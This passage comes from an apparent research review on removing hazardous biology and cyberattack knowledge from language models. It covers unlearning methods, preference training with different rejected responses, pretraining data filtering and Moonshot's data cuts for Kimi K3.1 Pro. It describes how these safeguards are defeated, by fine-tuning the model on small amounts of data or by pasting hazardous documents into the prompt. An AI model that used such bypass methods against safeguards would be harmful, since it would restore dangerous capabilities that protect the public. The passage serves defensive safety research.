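Other work adds protection to NPO. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that retraining on 60 samples of hazardous text raised the biology score of a model trained with NPO to 63%, but to only 36% when the model had the added protection. The protection helped in this test, but retraining on 60 samples is a light attack.

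Making a model resist relearning can also reduce its general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compares unlearning methods at settings where their WMDP scores are nearly identical and close to chance. One method designed to resist relearning left the model with an MMLU score of 41.4%, while the others stayed at about 54%. Judged only by their WMDP scores, the models would have looked equally safe, despite this loss of ordinary knowledge.

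### No test of different rejected responses

None of these studies varied the rejected responses and then measured how much hazardous knowledge the model retained. In the DPO run by Łucki and colleagues, the rejected response to a hazardous question was always the correct answer. The preference-training experiments that did vary the rejected responses measured refusals, jailbreaks or harmfulness scores, but not leftover knowledge. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether choosing better rejected responses removes more knowledge.

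The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Every version of the dataset would have the same questions, with the same refusals as the chosen responses. The rejected response would be the correct hazardous answer in one version, a confident but wrong answer in another, and a vague answer that complies without giving any facts in a third. After training, the researchers would compare the models' WMDP scores, then fine-tune each model on a few harmless examples and compare the scores again.

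If all the versions recovered equally well after fine-tuning, the choice of rejected response would matter only for behavior. If the model trained to reject correct answers still scored lower, rejecting those answers would have an effect that refusals alone cannot produce. The existing results give little reason to expect complete removal of the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues already tried rejecting the correct answers, the version aimed most directly at the knowledge, and fine-tuning on ten harmless examples undid most of the effect.

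### Leaving the material out of training

A model can't reveal hazardous knowledge it never learned, but Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter hazardous text out of the training data and repeat pretraining, because the datasets are so large. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of terms drawn from hazardous biology documents and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier was then used to select which of the remaining documents to discard. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of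 the computing power used for training.

The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also kept much of their resistance through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best existing methods that act after pretraining. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, such methods often failed within 100 steps. The two sets of experiments used different models and attacks, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

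A serious weakness of filtering is that the models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a web search. A filtered model might give no useful answer about a toxic gas, but then explain a document about it that the user pastes in. Adding circuit breakers helped, but none of the defenses resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Refusal training is therefore still useful in a filtered model, and it could include harmful rejected responses.

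The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology.

Moonshot tried a more limited form of removal on a far larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

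The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, although they doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still far more capable of attacks than the one it replaced.

The effect was small partly because Moonshot removed the data late in training. According to the Kimi announcement, K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

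Whether a dangerous ability remains after training probably also depends on the kind of ability. WMDP's biology questions mostly test facts, and many of those facts appear in a small share of documents that a filter can find. In Moonshot's test, the model gets a program's source code and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to produce a working exploit. Much of the skill needed is the ordinary ability to read and write code. Maier notes that Moonshot did not set out to teach hacking, and that the ability grew along with training on broad coding data. A developer can't filter out ordinary coding skill, or reject every use of it, without also making the model a worse programmer.
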